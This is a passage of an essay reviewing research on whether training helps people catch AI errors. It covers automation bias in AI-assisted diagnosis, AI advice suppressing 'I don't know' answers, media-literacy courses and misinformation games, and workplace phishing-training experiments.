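Operators who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice significantly more, but some still checked too little. Those who checked least tended to be the ones who followed the aid when it was wrong. The experiment had only 24 participants, too few to show that the training also made people less likely to follow wrong advice unless the effect was very large.

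A companion experiment suggests that people learn quite a narrow lesson. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used an aid that raised an alarm when something went wrong and diagnosed the fault. During training, some of the 24 participants experienced missed alarms, while others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced missed alarms later monitored the alarm function more closely and made fewer omission errors. But they did not check the diagnoses any more carefully, and they made as many commission errors as the others. They had apparently learned that the machine's alarms were unreliable without generalizing this to its diagnoses.

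In a 2000 study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick taught people about automation bias and the errors it causes. The training reduced commission errors, in which people follow wrong automated advice, but not omission errors, in which they miss problems the automation fails to flag. Two-person crews were as prone to both as people working alone.

One possible explanation fits these results reasonably well. When a recommendation appears on the screen, it reminds people who have just learned to be wary of recommendations to check it. An alarm that fails to sound gives no such reminder, so people can catch the failure only if they keep checking the instruments when nothing seems wrong. Experiencing such a failure may motivate them to do this more than a lecture would. The three experiments were small or briefly reported, but they contradict the claim that training cannot prevent automation bias at all,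 because each kind of training reduced some part of it.

Some apparent overreliance may not come from complacency. Alberdi et al. (2009), in a case study of computer-assisted cancer detection, argue that training does not address all of its causes. For instance, a doctor may reasonably treat the absence of a computer prompt as weak evidence that a scan is clear, and then miss a tumor that the computer failed to flag.

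### Forty-four doctors with twenty hours of training

The people in those experiments trained on one particular machine. The closest test of general AI-literacy training is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues. Its 44 doctors, from several medical institutions in Pakistan, had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically. The training was ten times as long as the French workshop and about 350 times as long as the Estonian lesson.

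Between June and August 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional reference sources. Half the doctors, chosen at random, received the recommendations as ChatGPT had written them. The other half received recommendations with clinically significant errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases.

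According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), the doctors named three possible diagnoses for each patient, listed findings for and against them, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

| | No planted errors | Planted errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
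|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy, whole answer | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages understate the effect of a planted error, because only three of the six cases they cover contained one. If both groups did equally well on the three clean cases, the gap on the other three was twice the average, or about 23 points for the whole answer and 29 for the top diagnosis, before adjustment. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, so those who read the flawed recommendations probably lost even more points.

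All the doctors had taken the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped or by how much. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or 30. The trial does show that doctors were still highly vulnerable to wrong advice after 20 hours of AI-literacy training that covered topics such as critical evaluation.

The study also had no group of doctors working without ChatGPT, so it is harder to say how much of the gap is automation bias. Suppose a doctor would score 75% alone and 85% with good advice. If she recognizes bad advice and ignores it completely, she shows no bias but still scores 10 points below a colleague who received good advice. Some of the 14 points may therefore reflect the lack of good advice, but probably not all of them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarizes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that included the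 missing comparison. In that study, incorrect AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below what people achieved without AI.

Additional measures seem able to help such doctors more than 20 hours of training alone. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, cues about the reliability of each recommendation raised AI-trained doctors' scores by 7.6 points.

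Trained people may follow wrong advice partly because they can't tell whether it is helping or harming their judgment. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations. The students then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot, and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than the remaining students did. So the students could tell that the chatbot had changed their minds, but apparently not whether it had changed them for the better. Every student had attended the lecture, so we don't know how students without it would have done.

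### Reliance and AI knowledge in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn's survey experiment covers a much wider range of people than the medical trials. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and France, had to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds to answer in each. In most test rounds, they then saw a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

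People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation. There were two possible answers and the advice was right half the time, so it was no better than chance and would have disagreed with the person's first answer in about half of those rounds. If few people switched away from an answer that the advice supported, they followed the advice in nearly half of the disagreements.

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people's AI background increased. They measured that background with an index combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People at the bottom of the index switched their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% further up the index and fell to 16% at the top. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If the same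 curve described how one person changes over time, a short course might make a novice rely on AI more, and only a long one would bring that reliance back down.

The falling part of the curve is weaker than those three percentages suggest. The coefficients that Horowitz and Kahn publish produce the figure of 16% at an index score of 1, but nobody in the survey scored above about 0.9. At 0.86, the highest score in their summary statistics, the curve gives about 19%, which is nearly back where it started. The coefficients also put the peak at about 0.42, while three-quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31. On the fitted curve, then, more AI background goes with more switching for at least three-quarters of the people surveyed. (The raw averages peak earlier, near the mean score of 0.23.)

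People also came to the survey with their backgrounds already formed, so the differences between novices and experts may have other causes, as with the literate programmers in the previous section. A change of answer counts as switching whether the advice was right or wrong, so a lower rate could mean better judgment or just more stubbornness.

A supplementary result from Horowitz and Kahn bears on judgment. Among people who had done poorly in the practice rounds, they compared switches that corrected a mistake with switches that replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The share that corrected a mistake rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. Horowitz (2026), in an article on nuclear stability, still expects automation bias to become less likely as knowledge and experience of AI grow. That may well be right, but the survey is weak evidence that a course would have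 this effect.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

People usually have to feel unsure about an answer before they check it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how AI advice affects that feeling. They ran five experiments, four of them with participants recruited in the United States. They asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that rarely appear in online text, and the model they used got nearly all of the questions wrong.

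In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI. In another experiment, confidence averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. Showing the advice automatically, as search engines now do with AI summaries, had much the same effect as letting people ask for it.

Three of the experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. These are the results of the experiment that reminded people of the payments before every question:

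| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payments | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI, no payments | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, payments | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, payments | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Over six questions, those rates would cost the average paid participant about 3 cents without AI and 36 cents with it, while declining every question would have cost nothing.

Participants who believed the chatbot made a mistake, though perhaps an understandable one. Chatbots had probably answered most of their past questions well, and nobody told them that these questions were chosen to make the model fail. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants did not know that. The experiments do not show how people behave when the advice is usually right.

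With money at stake, people asked the AI less often (4.5 times out of six, compared with 5.3) and gave more right answers, so they evidently had some judgment they had not been using. Marcoccia and colleagues connect this to older findings that holding people accountable for accuracy reduces automation bias. Similarly, in the Flinders interviews, even highly AI-literate users checked more when they would be held responsible for the result. Nobody in the film experiments was taught about AI, and Marcoccia and colleagues list AI literacy as a question for future research.

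### When errors become rare

AI models make far fewer mistakes than they did when many of these experiments took place. Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on several stronger models. These often answered five of the six correctly, but all of them got the question about the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway* wrong. Someone who asked the questions in order would have seen several correct answers before the wrong one, which would have looked just like the others.

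Research on visual search suggests that people are bad at catching rare errors. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people looked for a target object in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Later experiments found that people could see rare targets about as well as common ones, and missed more of them mostly because they were more willing to decide that nothing was there.

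Reading a chatbot's answer is a different task from scanning a picture, so applying this to AI users is an inference. But signal detection theory gives a reason to expect something similar, even from a perfectly rational user. Suppose a user wants to make as many correct decisions as possible, and minds rejecting a right answer exactly as much as accepting a wrong one. If p is the share of answers that are wrong, the best threshold is:

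c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

When half the answers are wrong, the logarithm is zero and so is the best threshold. As errors get rarer, the best threshold rises, and the user should demand stronger grounds for suspicion before rejecting anything. Here is what happens over 1,000 answers to the hypothetical user from the first section, whose d′ was 1.68 before any course:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Wrong answers caught | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
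|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 of 500 | 100 | 100 |
| 20% | 101 of 200 | 99 | 38 |
| 5% | 9 of 50 | 41 | 5 |
| 1% | 0 of 10 | 10 | 0 |

The user is equally able to tell right answers from wrong ones in every row. But the share of wrong answers they catch falls from 80% to 18% and then to almost nothing, because rejecting answers stops being worthwhile.

As models improve, their easy mistakes tend to disappear first. The remaining errors look more like right answers, which lowers d′. If d′ fell by half, this user would catch almost none of the 50 errors in the third row. Better checking skills raise d′. At 2.56, the level the user reached after practice in the first section's example, they would catch 28 of the 50 errors instead of 9.

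The table largely supports the objection that fewer errors also do less harm. When 1% of answers are wrong, the user hardly ever rejects a right answer and accepts 10 wrong ones, compared with 100 when half are wrong. A user who checks nothing but has an excellent model can easily be better off than a vigilant user with a poor one. In Hayden's class, the chatbot also helped far more students than it hurt.

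But the benefit is uneven. Between the first two rows, the model's error rate falls by more than half, but the number of accepted errors barely changes because the user becomes less careful by almost as much as the model improves. The reply also depends on people continuing to use AI for the same things. If a more reliable model leads someone to ask ten times as many questions, they will accept as many errors as before. If they start relying on it for drug doses as well as restaurant tips, each error may do more damage. Slides hosted by NASA describe a similar trade-off in aviation and spaceflight research, in which more automation brings greater benefits when the system works and greater problems when it fails, partly because the operators have lost track of the situation.

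High stakes also change the user's best threshold. If accepting a wrong answer is 19 times as bad as rejecting a right one, and 5% of answers are wrong, the best threshold returns to zero. The user then catches far more errors but also rejects far more right answers, as in the first section's example. But people using a chatbot for everyday questions may have no way of knowing which ones call for that much suspicion.

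## Does teaching people to doubt false claims make them doubt true ones?

Short lessons about false news often make people doubt true news too, much as the Estonian lesson about ChatGPT led students to reject more of its right answers. A longer course can apparently avoid most of this added doubt. In the Indian state of Bihar, teenagers who took a four-month course became less likely to believe false claims, and four months after the course ended they believed true ones about as readily as their peers did.

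These lessons teach media literacy, the ability to find, understand and judge what the media present. Researchers have tested media-literacy teaching on tens of thousands of people, so their results are the best available guide to the effects of teaching a whole public to judge information. The results may not fully apply to chatbots, because false news and chatbot errors differ in ways that matter for teaching.

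### How large the effects are

*Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* (2024) pooled 49 experiments with 81,155 participants and found an overall effect of d = 0.60. This d is the difference between the average scores of the taught and untaught groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary from person to person. (It is not the same as d′, the measure of sensitivity.) If scores follow a bell curve, each d corresponds to a rank:

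| Outcome | d | Share of untaught people whom the average taught person outscores |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelieving misinformation | 0.27 | 61% |
| Telling true from false information | 0.76 | 78% |
| Not sharing misinformation | 1.04 | 85% |
| All outcomes together | 0.60 | 73% |

If the teaching had no effect, the last column would read 50%. The average person who was taught moved up by only 11 places in 100 on belief, and the overall figure looks better mainly because of the other two outcomes. The figure for telling true from false also needs care. Researchers often measure this "discernment" by subtracting people's average rating of false news from their average rating of true news, and that difference can grow when people merely become more suspicious, as an example below shows.

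Courses with several sessions had larger effects than single sessions, and college students gained more than adults recruited through online job platforms. Both comparisons are between experiments that may have differed in other ways, so they don't prove that adding sessions to a course would improve it.

*Combatting the Misinformation Crisis* (Droog, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 80 experiments and found that most of the lessons tested helped people detect misinformation. Effects on attitudes were less consistent, and people can recognize a claim as false and still let it influence them. About 81% of the experiments took place online. Only 27.5% had plans registered in advance, which left researchers a lot of room to choose the analysis that gave the best result.

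### A four-month course in Bihar

Most of these lessons last minutes, while the media-literacy programs that governments run in schools last weeks or months. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) tested one of these longer programs. The researchers enrolled about 13,500 students aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages, then randomly assigned each village to a media-literacy course or a course in conversational English. Students signed up before they knew which course they would get, so the two groups should have been equally keen. Like the media-literacy course, the English course had four sessions with role-play and group exercises, so attending an unusual and engaging class can't explain the results.

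The media-literacy course consisted of four 90-minute sessions over 14 weeks, with homework in between. The first session explained what misinformation is and the harm it does. The second covered biases in the media and in people's own thinking. The third taught students how to judge a source, verify a claim and decide whether to share it. In the last, students practiced talking to relatives who spread false claims by acting out a family dinner, with one student as the parent and another as the child.

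The teachers taught students to notice when a claim had an emotional tone, not to believe it just because it came from someone of their own ethnic group, and to ask who would know whether it was true. For a health claim, that might be the local community health worker. The teachers did not tell students which news outlets to trust.

In the weeks after the course, interviewers asked students to rate eight health stories, four true and four false. The false ones included claims that cow urine cures COVID-19 and that exorcism treats snake bites. Only two of the eight had come up in class, and the results held when Amar and colleagues left those two out. About four months after the course, they phoned a random subset of 2,059 students, along with a parent or guardian of each. These are the effects in standard deviations:

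| | Weeks after the course | Four months after |
|---|---|---|
| Telling true from false health claims | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Telling true from false political claims | Not tested | 0.31 |
| Judging which sources to trust | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Parents telling true from false health claims | Not tested | 0.27 |

The effects are smaller than the meta-analysis would suggest, but more impressive than most of the results it included. The figures count every student assigned to the course, though only about half attended all four sessions. Students were also tested weeks or months after the last session, while many experiments test people minutes after a lesson.

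The political result matters most for AI literacy, which has to prepare people for questions no teacher could foresee. The course had avoided politics because a government agency was a partner, and the political stories went viral during India's 2024 election, after the course was over, so students must have learned something more general than a list of false health claims. The parents had not attended the course, but they may have learned from their children or from the summary sheets and homework the children brought home.

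Students who took the course were no better than the others at defining the biases they had studied, so a test of whether people can explain misinformation could miss a real improvement in judgment. The reverse happened in the Estonian trial, where students felt better informed but did not clearly catch more errors.

The course did less to make students act. They became less willing to pass on misinformation from friends, but not clearly more willing to correct it, although they had practiced this in class. The course had no overall effect on whether students chose a newspaper subscription over an entertainment magazine when interviewers offered them either, or on whether they agreed to become "truth ambassadors" who would dispel false claims in their communities. Only boys became more willing to act, which Amar and colleagues attribute to norms that discourage girls from public confrontation.

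Amar and colleagues estimate the cost at $4.84 per student, or less than $1 if existing schoolteachers taught the course and development costs were left out. The cheaper version might not work as well. The consulting partner chose 50 teachers, including journalists and fact-checkers, from 400 applicants. The English teachers came from a separate pool, so the teachers themselves may account for some of the effect. Students could also earn a government certificate, and they attended classes in fairly new libraries. The researchers warn against assuming that the results would carry over to ordinary public schools in similar regions.

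### Did the students just become more suspicious?

In the first survey, students who had taken the course were also slightly less likely to believe the true stories. Amar and colleagues consider this acceptable in a place where people trust nearly everything. Before the course, 90% of the students trusted newspapers, and even prominent Indian news outlets sometimes broadcast fabricated stories. The drop in belief did not last. Four months later, belief in true health claims was lower by a statistically insignificant 0.06 standard deviations, and belief in true political claims by 0.01.

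A skeptic could object that nearly everyone already believed the true health stories, including that smoking causes lung cancer. Beliefs that firm are hard to shake, so a general rise in suspicion might mostly lower belief in the false stories. Suppose that 55% of untaught students believe a false claim, as they did about exorcism and snake bites, and that 97% believe a true one. A course then makes everyone more suspicious without improving their judgment, and belief in the false claim drops to 43%. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, belief in the true claim drops only to about 94%. The gap has grown from 42 points to 51, so a researcher who subtracts one percentage from the other will report better discernment, even though d′, which measures how well students tell true claims from false ones, hasn't changed.

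The Bihar results probably reflect more than general suspicion. When almost everyone gives the same answer, the standard deviation is small, so even a three-point drop is sizable in standard deviations. In the example, general suspicion lowers belief in the true claim by about two-thirds as many standard deviations as belief in the false one. In Bihar, belief in false health claims was 0.33 standard deviations lower after four months, so suspicion alone should have lowered belief in the true ones by 0.2 or more. The estimated drop was 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval that reaches only to 0.14. The calculation is rough, because students answered on a four-point scale and the example's 97% is an assumption, but it suggests that the students got better at telling true claims from false ones.

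### The dispute over games

The same objection has caused a long argument about *Bad News*, a free browser game that more than a million people have played. Players build a social media following by spreading misinformation, and learn six common tricks as they do, such as impersonating someone or using emotional language. Its designers call this inoculation because they think a weakened dose of misinformation protects people against stronger doses later.

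Early studies found that players rated false headlines as less reliable after playing *Bad News*. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalyzed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, to find out whether players had also become more suspicious of true headlines. Players had rated headlines on a scale, such as 1 to 7. The reanalysis treats each point on the scale as a cutoff for calling a headline true, and plots the share of true headlines that pass against the share of false ones that pass. The area under the resulting curve shows how well people tell true from false, however suspicious they are. Where the true and false headlines were comparable, the games did not increase this area, and players rated both kinds as more false.

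*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports the same result from a new experiment, which four teams of Canadian undergraduates ran with 353 students. The students rated simulated tweets before and after playing either *Bad News* or *Tetris*. An earlier study with this design had used 18 false tweets and only 3 true ones, too few to learn much about true news, so the teams used 24 false and 8 true. After students played *Bad News*, their belief in the false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and their belief in the true ones fell by 0.51.

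One large study seemed to contradict this. Iyengar and colleagues tested about 1,000 people in India, and the reanalysis confirmed that these players got better at telling true headlines from false ones (d = 0.45). But everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, repeated the test with 150 Indian participants, about half of whom saw the sets in the opposite order. Overall, neither their ability to tell true from false nor their suspicion changed significantly. The sample was large enough to detect a moderate improvement but could easily have missed a very small one.

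*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that teaching people to doubt false claims doesn't make them doubt true ones. It reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable from unreliable information without making them more suspicious overall.

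That is a much larger body of data, but in *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford points out that all 33 experiments came from one extended research group. If they share a flaw, pooling them won't remove it. For example, if the false headlines all carried clear but unrealistic signs of falsehood, players could learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging real news. Stafford doesn't know of any such flaw, and the new analysis moved him toward thinking inoculation works.

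The two sides may disagree less about discrimination than it seems. Seabrooke and colleagues list 15 estimates of how discrimination changed after *Bad News*, some of them from experiments that added other exercises. Fourteen are above zero, but only Iyengar and colleagues' estimate is above 0.20. Most are too small to be statistically significant in a single experiment, but pooling many of them could well reveal a small, real gain. Many of the experiments had no control group, so some of that gain might come from participants rating headlines a second time.

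It is less clear whether the games also raise suspicion. Most early experiments on *Bad News* found an increase, sometimes a large one, but some later ones found none. The difference may be partly due to what people did besides play. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, by Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, reports an experiment in which suspicion rose by 0.35 standard deviations among people who only played the game, and by 0.16 among those who also did exercises with feedback on their answers. Even with feedback, people's ability to tell true claims from false ones improved by only 0.06.

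An analysis of experiments from many research groups would help most. *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024) is a plan for one. The researchers registered it before they had collected all the data, and they intend to estimate d′ and response bias separately for each experiment and then pool the results.

### Tips, and where people start

Tips are cheaper than games and much cheaper than courses. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested two kinds of tips in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, along with fact-checks and news coverage of misinformation. The 6,127 participants saw two posts on a mock Facebook page and then rated true and false claims. Some posts gave standard advice on spotting fake news. Others gave advice on spotting political bias,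 which the researchers expected to cause less doubt about true information.

The bias tips made Americans and Poles more skeptical of true claims without significantly reducing belief in false ones. The standard tips reduced belief in false claims in the United States and did not significantly increase skepticism of true claims in any of the three countries. So the paper's title fits the experiment as a whole better than it fits the standard tips, which are the most familiar kind of media-literacy advice. But neither kind of tip significantly improved Americans' or Poles' ability to tell true claims from false ones. All the effects in the United States had disappeared a week later, while the gains in Bihar lasted at least four months.

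The harm from added suspicion depends on how suspicious people already are. Pfänder and Altay, in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled data from 194,438 people in 40 countries who had rated true and false news, mostly without any teaching. Participants were good at telling the two apart (d = 1.12), but somewhat better at recognizing false news as false than true news as true (d = 0.32). A lesson that only makes such people more suspicious would worsen this imbalance, which matters all the more because most of the news they see in daily life is true.

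This starting bias toward doubt may depend on how researchers choose the news stories. Most of the experiments used false stories that fact-checkers had debunked, which are probably easier to spot than the average false story. Three American studies instead used headlines collected as news outlets published them. Participants were worse at telling true from false, and they erred toward believing too much.

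### How far a chatbot's answer resembles a news story

AI users seem to start out more like the people in those three studies. The Estonian students, for example, leaned toward trusting ChatGPT whether or not they had read the lesson. A little extra suspicion might therefore help AI users more than it helps news readers, at least where the AI is often wrong.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that media-literacy courses teach people to look for signs of falsehood that false news often has. Pfänder and Altay cite research showing that false news tends to be more sensational, surprising and politically slanted than true news. People usually write it to attract attention or to persuade, and the six tricks in *Bad News* are ways of doing that. But when a chatbot gives the wrong date for a treaty, the sentence has the same calm tone as the correct ones around it.

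Teaching people to look for certain signs can improve their ability to tell false claims from true ones (d′ in signal detection theory) only if false claims show those signs more often. Otherwise, the lesson can only make people more or less suspicious of everything. As an example from outside the news, Pfänder and Altay mention that people do no better than chance at detecting lies, because most of the verbal and nonverbal cues they rely on are unreliable.

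Knowing the source also helps less in judging a chatbot's answers than in judging news. People protect themselves from false news partly by avoiding outlets with a bad reputation, and in the United States and Europe their trust in outlets matches fact-checkers' ratings fairly well. A chatbot's right and wrong answers come from the same source, so people can't use its reputation to tell which answers are wrong, only how often it errs. A false story that has spread widely may already have a published correction, but a chatbot writes its answer for one person, and probably nobody else has checked it.

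Many chatbots now cite sources that users can check, but the citations can be wrong. Stafford quotes BBC-led research in which 31% of AI assistants' answers about the news had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions. Newer assistants may well do better, but users still need to open the links to verify an answer.

The difference has exceptions. Some AI errors are visible to anyone who looks, like the map that labeled Egypt "Sopth", and others contradict something else in the same answer. People also use chatbots to write deliberate misinformation. Media-literacy lessons apply directly to that, though AI-written text may have fewer clumsy mistakes that give it away. Pfänder and Altay treat headlines written by language models as indistinguishable from real ones.

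The Bihar course's advice to ask who would actually know, and to check with them, is the part most likely to help AI users, because it works even when the text looks perfect. The students' success with political claims is some evidence that such habits carry over to new subjects. But false political and health stories often share the same emotional tone and spread through the same WhatsApp groups, so students could have judged the political claims by recognizing familiar signs. Amar and colleagues tested the course as a whole, so their results can't show how much of the gain came from learning the signs and how much from learning to check.

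## Does security-awareness training change what employees do?

Security-awareness training teaches employees a lot about online scams, but in large workplace experiments it hardly changes how often they fall for one. Employees seem to be more useful for reporting scams than for resisting them. When a scam email reaches a whole company, a few quick reports can protect many employees. Untrained staff report scams about as often as trained staff.

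Most of this research concerns phishing, in which a scammer poses as someone trustworthy to get people to click a link, open a file or give up a password. Many employers test and train their staff with fake scam emails, a practice called simulated phishing. Only employees who click see the lesson, a web page with a notice that the email was a test and a list of the signs they missed. Researchers call this embedded training, and it is based on the idea that people learn best right after a mistake.

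These experiments are useful for thinking about AI literacy mainly because they take place during ordinary work. The Estonian students knew that their task was to judge ChatGPT's answers, whereas a busy employee reading email probably isn't thinking about scams. Similarly, someone using a chatbot to finish a report may not be thinking about its errors. Phishing researchers also measure whether employees report suspicious messages. Reporting is the third step of user oversight, and the trials of AI teaching didn't measure it.

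### What people know and what they do

Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024), in *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users*, pooled 69 studies. These are the average effects in standard deviations:

| Outcome | d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, attitudes and other precursors of behavior | 1.02 | 0.58 to 1.46 |
| Behavior | 0.36 | −0.09 to 0.80 |
| All outcomes together | 0.75 | 0.58 to 0.92 |

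If scores follow a bell curve, as is usually assumed, the average trained person outscores about 85% of untrained people on knowledge and attitudes, but only 64% on behavior. The interval for the effect on behavior includes zero, so training may not change behavior at all. But the interval also reaches 0.80, which would be a large effect, so Prümmer and her colleagues overstate the result when they write of a "clear inability" to change behavior.

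The behavior figure may also be too high, because some of the 33 studies that measured behavior relied on people's own accounts of what they did, according to the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*. No teaching method was clearly better than the others. Large experiments that record actual clicks measure the effect of training more precisely.

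### Eight months at a hospital system

Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, through eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing in 2023. The hospital used ten different emails in all. The researchers randomly assigned employees to five groups. Employees in the control group who clicked on an email saw only an error page. Those in the other four groups saw general tips, a general question-and-answer lesson, or a version of either one adapted to the email they had clicked on.

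Averaged over the ten emails, 13.8% of the control group clicked, compared with 12.0% of the groups offered training. That drop of 1.7 points (before rounding) is too consistent to be chance, but it is tiny next to the differences between emails. Here are five of the ten:

| What the email was about | Control group clicked | Training groups clicked (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
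| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Enrollment in benefits | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

An employer who sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June would see clicks fall from about 31% to 2%, and might well credit the training rather than the change of email. Ho and colleagues suspect that this mistake explains some of the better results in earlier studies, which had no untrained group for comparison.

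The effect is small partly because embedded training reaches so few people. In a typical round, only about 10% of the staff clicked and were shown a lesson. Many of the others needed one too, since 56% of all staff had clicked at least once by the end. People left within ten seconds on over half of the visits to a lesson and finished it on only 24%, though some visits recorded as zero seconds may come from browsers that blocked the timer. Fatigue doesn't seem to explain the low completion rate, because people were about as likely to finish on their first visit as on later ones.

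The drop of 1.7 points therefore measures the effect of a program that most people ignored, and is weak evidence of what the lessons would do for someone who studied them. All hospital staff must also take an annual security course, but Ho and colleagues found no clear relationship between how recently people had taken it and how often they clicked. The course could be useless, or its benefits could never fade, and there was no untrained group to show which. But earlier studies found that the gains from security training fade within months, so a lasting benefit seems unlikely.

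In the most encouraging result, people who completed a question-and-answer lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than people who were shown such lessons but never finished one. But people chose whether to finish, and conscientious employees may be both more likely to complete a lesson and less likely to click. Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because people who finished the pages of tips did no better than those who didn't. I put little weight on that comparison, because finishing a page of tips took only a click at the bottom, while finishing a question-and-answer lesson meant answering every question.

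Comparing employees by the training they were randomly assigned is fairer, and it shows no visible advantage for the interactive lessons. Averaged over the ten emails, 12.0% of those offered interactive lessons clicked, compared with 12.1% of those offered tips. But so few people finished that even a real 19% benefit for those who did would barely change these averages.

### A company where trained staff clicked more

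Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun found a worse result for training in *Phishing in Organizations* (2022). They worked with a company with more than 56,000 employees and businesses including logistics, finance and transport. Over 15 months from July 2019, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. Half of them, chosen at random, were taken to a training page if they fell for one. The page, which they didn't have to read, explained the test, pointed out the signs in that email, and offered a video and quizzes.

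Each half was sent roughly 59,000 emails. The half offered training clicked 3,593 times (6.1%), and the other half clicked 3,087 times (5.2%). The gap was wider for dangerous actions, such as entering a password on the fake site, with 2,730 in the training half and 2,155 in the other.

One possible explanation is that the page made people feel protected. In a questionnaire after the experiment, 43% of those who remembered the page said it made them feel safe, and 40% chose the statement that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Just 151 of the 1,000 people invited gave complete answers, so this is only a reasonable guess.

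Clicks fell by 1.7 points with training at the hospital and rose by 0.9 at this company. Optional training pages seem to raise or lower clicks only slightly, which helps explain why Dawkins and Haney (2026), in *Beyond the Click*, still call the subject "hotly-debated".

Warnings worked much better in the same experiment. A third of the employees saw a short notice above each simulated email saying the email looked suspicious, a third saw a longer notice that gave reasons, and a third saw no notice.

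| Notice above the email | Clicks | Share of emails clicked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,964 | 10.1% |
| Short | 1,427 | 3.6% |
| Detailed | 1,289 | 3.3% |

The short notice cut clicks by 64% and the detailed one by 67%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People see a notice while they are deciding what to do, but they may see a training page weeks before the next scam.

These figures probably overstate how much warnings would help in practice. The warnings appeared only on simulated phishing emails, so every one was correct. A real email filter also flags some harmless messages, and people who see many false warnings may start to ignore them. Lain and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests that also put warnings on legitimate emails.

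### Reminders and repeat clickers

A training page teaches people about phishing and also reminds them that it exists. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these two effects by sending three simulated phishing emails over six weeks to each of 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. Some of those who fell for one saw a training page. Others got an email the next morning, copied to their manager, saying that a second failure would mean compulsory training. The control group got no follow-up.

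| What followed a failed test | People who failed at least one | Fell for two emails | Fell for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training page | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Email threatening compulsory training | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |

Both groups did better than the control group, and they didn't differ significantly in how often people gave up their passwords, so the content of the lesson seems to add little to the reminder. But the numbers are small (the 7.9% is ten people), and the email was also a threat, so the experiment didn't test a reminder by itself.

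The researchers also found no benefit from the compulsory training that followed a second failure. Only about 20 people in the email group failed twice, which is too few to rule out a sizable benefit.

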